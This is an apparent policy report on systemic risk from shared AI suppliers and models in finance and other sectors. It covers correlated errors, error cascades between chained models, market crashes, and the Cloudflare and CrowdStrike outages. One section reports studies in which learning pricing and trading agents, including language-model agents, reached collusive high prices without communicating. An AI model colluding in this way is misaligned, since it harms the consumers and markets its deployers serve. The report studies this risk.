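| Do the errors have a common cause? | The model version, supplier and data source behind each decision |
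| Are people worse off? | Later debts, evictions, interest paid, or months without work |

Existing records often don't show how different firms treated the same applicant. For example, US employers with at least 100 staff report the make-up of their workforce each year, but only as anonymous totals. In their hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain data from screening companies, which can see the same person's results at many employers. They also warn against using market share as a substitute for this data, because one company's models may disagree with one another, and different companies' models may reject the same people.

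For language models, a regulator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It could ask two banks' models whether an applicant earns more than £2,000 a month, and then whether she earns £2,000 or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, such checks exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted in their written answers. The checks can't detect cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

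In lending, one experiment could measure both how many refusals are wrong and how much harm refusal does. Suppose five banks with identical models all refuse the same 1,520 people, of whom 920 would repay. The regulator arranges loans for 200 of them, chosen at random, and follows another 200 who stay refused. About 121 of the borrowers repay, so the regulator would estimate that 61% of the refusals were wrong, give or take seven percentage points. If 16 of the refused group lose their homes within a year, compared with six of the borrowers, being refused everywhere is probably the reason, because only chance decided who got a loan. The 79 defaults would cost about £395,000, and someone other than the banks might have to pay. Employers could do something similar more cheaply by interviewing a random sample of the applicants their software rejected.

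## Do interacting systems amplify one another's actions?

Five banks can all refuse the same applicant without influencing one another, because they read the same faulty file. Systems can also do harm by passing errors down a chain, or by reacting to one another until a small disturbance becomes a large one. But interaction can dampen a disturbance too, for example when a busy supplier raises its prices and customers go elsewhere.

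### Errors that pass down a chain

A model usually can't detect a wrong input if the value is plausible. Suppose a fault at a credit bureau lowers 5% of its scores by 25 points. Each wrong score is within the normal range, and the average drops by only 1.25 points. A lender that monitors the average will probably see nothing unusual, and it will charge the affected customers the higher rate its model sets for riskier people.

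Something similar happened in 2022 at Equifax, one of the three largest US credit bureaus. From 17 March to 8 April, a coding error on the server that ran its scoring models lowered the scores of about 76,000 people in New York alone, by the company's estimate (National Mortgage News, *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*). The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, found that Equifax had put "test code" into the live system and sold inaccurate scores. Some lenders and insurers charged customers more as a result (Hudson Valley Press, *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*). In August 2026 Equifax agreed to a $100 million settlement that may cover about 4 million people, though it denies wrongdoing (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

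The cause was a programming mistake that didn't involve machine learning. But a mistake a model had learned would reach lenders the same way, and could be harder to find because no line of code would be wrong.

### Corrections that break the next model

Repairing a model can also harm other models that use its output. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drawing on their experience as engineers at Google, explain in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a model trained on a miscalibrated input adjusts to it. Correcting that input without warning therefore makes the model's predictions wrong.

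Suppose a supplier's software overstates applicants' monthly income by 10%, and a bank trains its credit model on those figures. The model learns to associate a reported income of £2,200 with the repayment record of someone who earns £2,000. When the supplier fixes its software, that person's income is reported as £2,000, and the model treats her as if she earned about £1,820. The bank may then refuse her because of the correction, even though her income hasn't changed.

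The supplier might not know that the credit model exists. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumer" for a system that uses a model's output without the owner's knowledge. They also describe teams that build a small model to correct a larger one, and then another to correct the correction. Eventually, improving any one of the models makes the whole system worse.

Retraining the credit model would solve the income problem, but retraining doesn't always work. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested a driving system in which one model estimated distances from a pair of cameras and others used the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They reduced the distance model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detectors. One car detector's precision score still fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100, and one pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4 to 27.6.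 A second pedestrian detector's score barely changed.

The cars were harder to detect because the new distance model was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the distances had improved. But the researchers had also trained the detector on people further away, whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained it only on nearby people, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

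This experiment covered one driving system, so it can't show how often such failures happen in business, but their cause could easily occur there. A bureau might make its score more accurate for mortgage borrowers but slightly less accurate for people who want small loans, and its own tests could still show an improvement on average.

Wu and colleagues also show how a chain can lose information when one of its models improves. Suppose a bank compares two suppliers' estimates of income, and a large disagreement is a useful warning. If the less accurate supplier adopts its rival's model, its estimates improve, but the bank no longer has a second opinion.

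Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen version of each input until the teams that use it have tested the new one. This would have protected the applicant whose income seemed to fall, but a frozen version goes out of date and costs money to maintain. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) proposes checkpoints between models, where software would send very uncertain outputs to a person or a back-up instead of passing them on. The paper presents this as a research problem and doesn't measure how many errors it would stop. Such a checkpoint would probably have missed Equifax's scores, which looked normal.

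### The flash crash of May 2010

Programs that react to one another can amplify a disturbance much faster than a chain that passes on an error. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The crash began in the E-mini, a contract worth more than $50,000 whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The times below are in New York time and come from the official report and the trading records in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010).

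| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level early that day, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price rises 6.4% over the next 23 minutes |
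| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it started, and most other prices have recovered |

The fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

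A simple calculation shows how strong this feedback could be. If other business accounts for V contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading as it changes hands, the program's sales per minute settle at

S = 0.09(V + kS), or S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09k)

With V at 10,000, the program sells about 1,640 contracts a minute if k is 5 and 9,000 if k is 10. If k is above about 11, sales keep growing. As in the branching calculation for cascades, a small change in k near this limit has a large effect on sales. The values of k are invented, and in a real market falling prices eventually attract buyers.

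Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. When prices were about to move, these traders took the last contracts available at the old price before slower traders could, which pushed the price further. Traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares carried the fall into the stock market, where falling prices triggered customers' standing instructions to sell. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini with orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash.

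### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old code and a bad installation. Its router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, followed fixed rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the sequence in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

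- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 staff moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order, and never retested the function.
- From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
- From about 8:01 am on 1 August, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
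- The eighth server then began sending orders for 212 customer requests and, without the counter, didn't stop when it had filled them.
- While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then activated Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

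Knight's failure is weaker evidence of amplification between firms than the flash crash is. Knight's software kept sending orders because it never received notice that the orders were complete, and it would have done so even if no other firm had reacted. Both cases involved mainly rule-based software, so they show what high-speed automation can do even without machine learning.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

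Learning systems can also influence one another without causing a crash. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two competing sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning. This method tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of the profit each one brings in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. Each program could choose among 15 prices and saw only the prices from the previous round. The researchers measured the results on a scale from full competition to monopoly:

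Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit, π_N is the profit under normal competition and π_M is the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. Δ was typically between 70% and 90%. If each firm would earn £100 under competition and £150 under monopoly, a Δ in this range means it earned between £135 and £145. The programs had no way to communicate. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and over several rounds both returned to high prices. Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

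The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in an unchanging market, and few real sellers could experiment for that long. Evidence from German petrol stations suggests something similar may happen in practice. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first published as a working paper in 2020, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices and how fast it responded to rivals.

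In the 2020 version, adoption raised profit margins by about 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and didn't rise if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, and they couldn't inspect how it set prices.

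*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found a similar effect in simulated financial trading. Without communicating, learning programs earned more than they would have in a competitive market. Sometimes each program held back because aggressive trading would bring retaliation. In noisier markets, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which made them give up on aggressive trades too readily after unlucky losses. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss this second kind of collusion. A trading halt wouldn't help with either kind, because prices may be calm.

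### Fifty freight buyers and twenty carriers

Language-model agents may act alike without long training. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which such agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. It also cites 2026 experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when varying them would have earned more, whereas people learned to vary theirs.

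Ezaki and colleagues tested what happens when a market pushes back. They simulated 50 companies that each needed a truckload carried every day for 30 days. A language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google read a list of up to 20 carriers and ranked three. The first of these with room took the load, and if all three were full, nobody carried it. Total capacity was 1.3 times expected demand. Carriers also adjusted their prices each day:

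new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (demand ÷ capacity − 1)]

Demand here includes loads the carrier turned away, so a carrier asked to carry three times its capacity raised its price by 20%, up to a fixed maximum.

On the first day, many agents chose the same carriers. In the main runs, which used OpenAI's model and showed all 20 carriers, between 14 and 37 of the 50 companies chose the most popular carrier. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. By the end of the month their share was 42%, compared with 18% if companies had chosen at random. In one run, the first-day favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%.

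Capacity limits were the main reason the favourite lost share. With slower price changes, it lost customers more slowly but ended with a similar share. Companies turned away by popular carriers tried new ones, which then earned ratings. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 on the study's scale and halved the companies' gains from trade. It also didn't always work, as the top three carriers' final share ranged from about a third to more than 60% across ten runs.

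The researchers then changed the platform's design, one feature at a time:

| Change to the platform | Top three carriers' share at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Carriers always listed in the same order | about 42% |
| Popularity scores shown | about 44% |
| Companies split among three AI suppliers' models | 41% |
| Each carrier's remaining capacity shown | 29% |

Showing remaining capacity was the only change that had a clear effect. It also doubled the companies' gains, because they stopped sending loads to carriers that were already full. Splitting the companies among three suppliers did little, because all three suppliers' models tended to choose the same carrier. The study ran each change only five times, so it could have missed modest effects.

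The length of the list also mattered. With ten carriers or fewer on each list, the top three ended with about 26% to 31% of first choices when companies used OpenAI's model. This is partly because companies that see different short lists can't all choose the same carrier. With Anthropic's model, the share stayed in a similar range even when the list had 20 carriers. When companies used a single scoring formula instead of language models and saw all 20 carriers, only 23% of loads found a carrier, compared with about 90% with the language models.

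Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day crowding as an upper limit because all 50 agents had almost the same instructions, whereas real companies would write their own. The simulated carriers also never tried to outwit the agents. The study is still good evidence that we can't predict how a market will end up by testing how similarly agents choose, since the same agents produced very different results under different rules.

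Nobody has published an equivalent result for banks' trading agents. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a study with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in June 2026. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage investment portfolios. Researchers will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike. They also plan to examine whether the models amplify price moves under stress, and to test ways of changing the models' behaviour. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has announced no findings.

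### Stopping a feedback loop

**Trading halts** stop the trades that programs are reacting to and give buyers time to return. In the flash crash, the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened from 0.25 points to 6.5, just before trading paused for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders enter new orders and so led to the recovery. The timing supports this, but CME has an interest in the success of its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. Kirilenko and colleagues favour more such pauses, followed by an auction that brings all the waiting buyers and sellers together.

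A halt can make matters worse if it covers only part of a market. In 2010, share prices kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how many trading firms withdrew because of their own safety limits. These withdrawals protected the individual firms but together removed buyers that the rest of the market needed.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they expect. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the scheme. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the small gap between the limits gave frightened investors a reason to sell quickly.

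Order limits work earlier, by preventing one firm from sending too much. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped it in about one second. US rules had required automatic limits since 2011, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight for breaking them. But limits that are too tight can block sales a firm urgently needs to make, and they don't help when hundreds of firms each send a modest order in the same direction.

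A kill switch disconnects a system altogether. Knight had no clear instructions for when to do this, so its router continued trading while staff searched for the fault. A partial shutdown is also risky. According to the SEC, Knight spread the problem by removing the new code from seven servers. Even a clean shutdown would have left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Switching off every trading agent in a market would also remove the agents willing to buy.

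Stress tests may reveal a feedback loop before it starts, though they can't interrupt one in progress. The Bank of England is running scenario analysis and simulations of AI risks, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, Breeden says that the work will inform the Bank's system-wide exercises and that the Bank will also add AI scenarios to its cyber tests. These tests have no track record yet of predicting how AI agents behave in a real crisis, and they could do harm if every firm prepared for the same scenario in the same way.

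### Slower systems

The findings on chained models apply fairly directly outside markets. If a hospital uses one model to estimate how ill patients are and another to allocate beds based on those estimates, correcting the first model can make the bed allocations worse, even if each model updates only once a day.

The evidence on market crashes applies much less well to a benefits agency, which has no prices that can fall within seconds. If an error grows by 20% each time two systems react to each other, it doubles in four rounds. That takes four seconds if they react every second, but four months if they react monthly, which gives staff time to step in. However, Sculley and colleagues point out that gradual feedback is harder to detect, especially when organisations rarely update their models.

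Suppose a tax agency and a housing agency use each other's risk scores. A mistake adds 10 points to a woman's tax score. The housing agency's model adds 60% of that rise to its own score, and the tax agency's model then adds 60% of the housing rise to her tax score. After several monthly exchanges, her tax score has risen by 10 / (1 − 0.6²), or about 15.6 points. A caseworker may think that two agencies independently consider her a risk, when both are reacting to one mistake. The agencies could prevent this by recording the source of each part of a score, so that each can ignore any part of the other's score that came from its own.

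Hiring and health care have limited places, so the freight study offers some guidance. If patients' agents all try to book the same clinic, showing the waiting time before they book might spread patients across clinics, as showing capacity did for the carriers. No experiment has tested this. A patient who waits may also become more ill, whereas a shipper only pays for a delay. Job markets may correct themselves too slowly to help. Much of the crowding in the freight market disappeared in the first week, after seven rounds of choices, but seven rounds would take more than a year for employers that recruit every two months.

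## Can dependence on shared suppliers be contained?

One supplier's fault can stop hundreds of organisations that never exchange data, whereas models can amplify one another's errors only if they are linked in some way. Each organisation can protect itself with contracts, back-ups and a plan for changing supplier, but it usually can't tell how many others rely on the same back-up.

### What UK financial firms buy from others

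The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is the Bank and the FCA's fourth survey of the subject. DIGIT reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

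| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Systems that firms rate as high-materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share of those reported | 73% | 79% |

High-materiality systems are those that firms themselves consider most important to their business. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that there are more of these systems than in 2024, though they make up a smaller share of all systems. The share of them supplied by third parties rose from 35% to 53%, so the number of third-party systems of this kind in the survey must have grown by at least half. But two-thirds more firms responded this time, so the average firm may have no more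 of them than before.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they develop themselves. 77% reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed, and 24% reported it for third-party AI. Wraight adds that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. The most commonly reported difficulty with governance, chosen by 54%, was applying model risk management to suppliers' models.

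Of the firms that completed the survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that does neither may not find out that an automatic update has changed a bought-in model until customers complain.

Few firms have given AI agents much freedom. Only 2%, or about two firms, have broadly autonomous agents, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The most common agents help staff write code or do office work, so losing the supplier of one would mostly slow staff down.

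These figures describe the firms that answered and may not represent the industry. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the survey was voluntary. Firms also judged their own knowledge and the importance of their systems. The ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of the total, so percentages of systems largely reflect a few heavy users. The regulators also warn against close comparison with earlier years, because the respondents and the scope changed. Among respondents, 40% rate reliance on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years.

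### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters internet traffic for other companies' websites. For about three hours in November 2025, visitors to many of those sites saw error pages. The services affected included X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file used by its bot-detection model, which uses machine learning to score how likely each request to a website is to come from a program instead of a person. The file listed the model's inputs, about 60 in all. Software rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network because attackers change their methods quickly.

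At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database used to generate the file. The query that built the file selected a table's columns without specifying a database. After the change, the query also returned columns from an underlying copy of the table, so the file listed inputs more than once and more than doubled in size.

Cloudflare's traffic software had reserved memory for 200 inputs. It crashed when it received a file with more, although it could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate equipment, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent out an old one. Most traffic was flowing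 again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would therefore have turned away many real people, with no error page to warn their owners that the scores were wrong.

Machine learning was part of the cause of the Cloudflare outage. The model needed fresh inputs to keep up with attackers, so Cloudflare had a system that could send a faulty file to its whole network within minutes. The outage was not caused by a bad prediction, and testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the fault.

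### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes machine-learning models, but they had no part in its outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the outage to a file of rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, which is separate from the models.

A new type of CrowdStrike rule had 21 fields, but the company's software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never read the missing value. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a rule that checked the 21st field. The software tried to read the missing value and crashed Windows.

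The crash affected millions of computers, including some at airlines, banks and health services, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. Cloudflare could repair its network by replacing one file centrally, but many CrowdStrike customers had to send staff to fix computers one at a time. The number of machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

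A bank could have validated all its models and still been hit by either outage. Validators would have little reason to examine the security software on the computer that runs a credit model.

### Contracts, updates and fallback processes

A deployer's first protection is its contract, in which it can ask for the right to inspect test results, recover its data, and receive prompt notice of faults. The trade association techUK also wants contracts to cover the withdrawal of AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). If the bank's full validation takes 60 working days (about 12 weeks) and its supplier can withdraw a model on 30 days' notice, the bank will have to choose between an unvalidated replacement and no model.

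Contracts are less useful for recovering losses. Delta Air Lines put the cost of the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. A small lender would have even less power than an airline to negotiate a higher cap.

**Notice of updates** gives a deployer time to test a change, provided the deployer can also postpone it. The bank could keep 1,000 past applications and run them through the old and new versions of a purchased model. If 12 decisions change, an officer can read those 12 files before the bank accepts the update. CrowdStrike has since let customers choose when and where they receive new rules. But a bank that delays a security update for a week remains open to new attacks during that week.

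Staged updates protect even customers who do no tests of their own. If a supplier with 1,000 customers sends an update to ten of them first and waits an hour, a fault that crashes computers harms ten organisations instead of 1,000. CrowdStrike adopted this approach after its outage. But an hour is far too short to find a less obvious fault. If an update made a credit model wrongly refuse an extra 2% of creditworthy applicants, a bank with 10,000 applications a year would see about one extra refusal every two days. The supplier would have sent the update to everyone long before anybody noticed.

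**Fallback processes** let the bank keep making decisions while a model is unavailable. If it uses a supplier's model to read payslips, staff can read them instead. At 40 applications a working day and 20 minutes each, that takes two people. Staff can't replace a fraud model that checks 500,000 payments a day, since 30 seconds per payment would require more than 500 people. The fallback for that model has to be a simpler program, perhaps one that delays large payments to new recipients and lets the rest through.

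If a score doesn't arrive, a lender's system should mark it as missing and send the case to a person, instead of reporting a score of zero, as Cloudflare's older software did.

### When a second supplier fails too

A deployer can also keep a second supplier ready. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both are down together for about nine hours a year. The second supplier still helps, but the deployer is without service for about 40 times as long as it would expect if it assumed the failures were unrelated.

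The Cloudflare outage shows how hard such links are to see. The same oversized file disrupted services at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a firm that used OpenAI's models and kept Anthropic's as a back-up could have had trouble with both, even though the two suppliers would seem independent. Its losses would have depended on which services it used and how it connected to them.

Two software companies may build their products on the same base model. The evidence is mixed on whether the products will then make the same mistakes. But if both companies reach the model through its developer's servers and the developer switches it off, both products stop working. A company that runs a downloaded copy is safer from this, though it may still use the same cloud provider as the other company.

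Governments can also remove several suppliers at once. In 2026, US export controls cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's latest models (Computer Weekly, July 2026, describing a report by a committee of British MPs). Washington then restricted OpenAI's latest models to a small group of approved US organisations. The Anthropic restriction was short. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the company withdrew two models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. A British bank that depended on one of them would still have needed a replacement for 19 days, and a second American supplier might have faced similar restrictions.

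Before paying for a second supplier, a deployer should ask both suppliers which cloud, base model and network services they use, and which country's government could stop them from operating. If they refuse to answer or don't know, the deployer can't assume that they would fail independently, and a simpler model on its own computers might be the better back-up.

### Rehearsing an exit

An exit plan sets out how a deployer would leave a supplier for good. Besides new software, a bank's plan for replacing a credit model has to cover choosing a new threshold, validating the new model, retraining officers, and keeping the old records in a form the bank can still read. The bank can't simply keep its old threshold of 12%, because the new model may give an applicant a 9% chance of default where the old one gave 13%.

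The bank can rehearse its exit plan to check that it works. It could score 500 past applications with the replacement and compare the results, then use the replacement on live cases for one day, with an officer checking each refusal. It might discover that the old supplier holds the only copy of some data, or that the one employee who understood the connection has left. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the law on technology risk in finance, requires firms to test their exit plans for services that support critical or important functions.

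A successful rehearsal by one bank doesn't show that 50 banks could switch at once. Suppose they all name the same back-up supplier, which has room for ten more customers of their size. Each bank passes its own test, but if the main supplier fails, 40 of them have no back-up. Recovery can cause a similar rush. When Cloudflare restored its service, a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded the page where customers manage their accounts, and it took until about 15:30 to add enough capacity.

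Only someone who can see all 50 plans can find this problem in advance. A regulator could add up the capacity that banks expect from each back-up supplier, or ask all the banks to rehearse their plans on the same day.

### Supervising the suppliers

Britain and the EU have both given financial regulators direct powers over some suppliers. In Britain the Treasury decides which companies are "critical third parties", whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. MPs had pressed the Treasury to act, and in April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", Insurance Journal reported.

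In July the Treasury designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA began overseeing them on 13 July. The regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for these suppliers, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, as Tech Monitor explains.

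Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities choose the critical providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed how important each provider was to the financial system, whether firms used it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and IBM.

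One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It can't penalize a provider for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. That threat is weak against a very large cloud provider, because carrying it out could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

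| | UK regime | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice | The three EU supervisory authorities |
| First designations | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Companies designated | 4 | 19 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |

Authorities may yet designate specialist AI developers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December expected these developers to come under direct supervision through DORA. In Britain, the Treasury Committee asked the government in January to designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes Hillier's later, milder view that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury says it intends to designate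 only a few suppliers.

Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, so the British regime may reach some models indirectly. But it covers only services whose failure could harm the financial sector as a whole. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that oversight is limited to the resilience of these services and that banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. If a cloud company stays online all year while a model it hosts misreads thousands of payslips, the regime may not cover those errors.

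Geography also limits oversight. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that risk managers doubt how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud providers, even when their European subsidiaries are on the list. A subsidiary in Dublin may be unable to change software that its parent company writes in Seattle.

From 18 March 2027, new rules will require British firms to report operational incidents and important third-party arrangements. HSF Kramer expects this information to help regulators recommend further designations. The reports will reveal shared base models only if firms find out which models their direct suppliers rely on.

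Supplier oversight can address only part of the problem. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed about a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). This share doesn't measure the damage, since a failure at a shared supplier may stop many firms, while an internal failure usually stops only one. But it does suggest that even if a bank relied on regulators to manage its suppliers, it would still have to prevent most failures itself.

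Neither regime has been running long enough to show whether it reduces outages. A fair test would compare the periods before and after designation on how often designated suppliers fail, how many financial firms each failure stops, and how long recovery takes. Both regimes also apply only to finance. A hospital on the same cloud would benefit from a more reliable service, but regulators using these powers don't have to check whether the hospital has a back-up.

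### Why insurers fear many losses at once

Insurance can pay for losses that aren't prevented, but it works best when customers don't all claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year because of an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay £100 million a year. If the failures are unrelated, it will pay more than £130 million in fewer than one year in 400.

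Now suppose all 10,000 firms depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs every firm £1 million. The average loss is still £100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £10 billion in a year when the supplier fails. An insurer with £130 million would go bankrupt and leave nearly all the claims unpaid.

Insurers limit their losses from a shared supplier's failure by capping what they pay and making customers bear the first part of each loss. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, so some companies that lost sales during Cloudflare's three-hour outage may have been unable to claim anything.

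Some insurers have started to exclude AI altogether. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for certain liability policies, which would rule out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use them.

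Each insurer can choose whether to use Verisk's wording, and an exclusion for generative AI would not normally affect a claim about an ordinary credit model. W. R. Berkley's wording is much broader. A bank with such a policy could be uninsured for a dispute over a single automated refusal, although one refusal poses no danger of simultaneous losses. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. Deployers need to read the exclusions in all their policies, because a loss may be covered neither by a cyber policy that covers attacks nor by a liability policy that excludes AI.

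Excluding supplier outages from insurance gives deployers a stronger reason to arrange back-ups, since they bear more of the cost, but it also concentrates losses on firms that may not survive them. Insurers might do better to offer cheaper cover to firms that disclose their suppliers and practise switching away from them. An insurer with thousands of such customers could then see if, say, 4,000 of them used the same base model, and limit its exposure before a failure.

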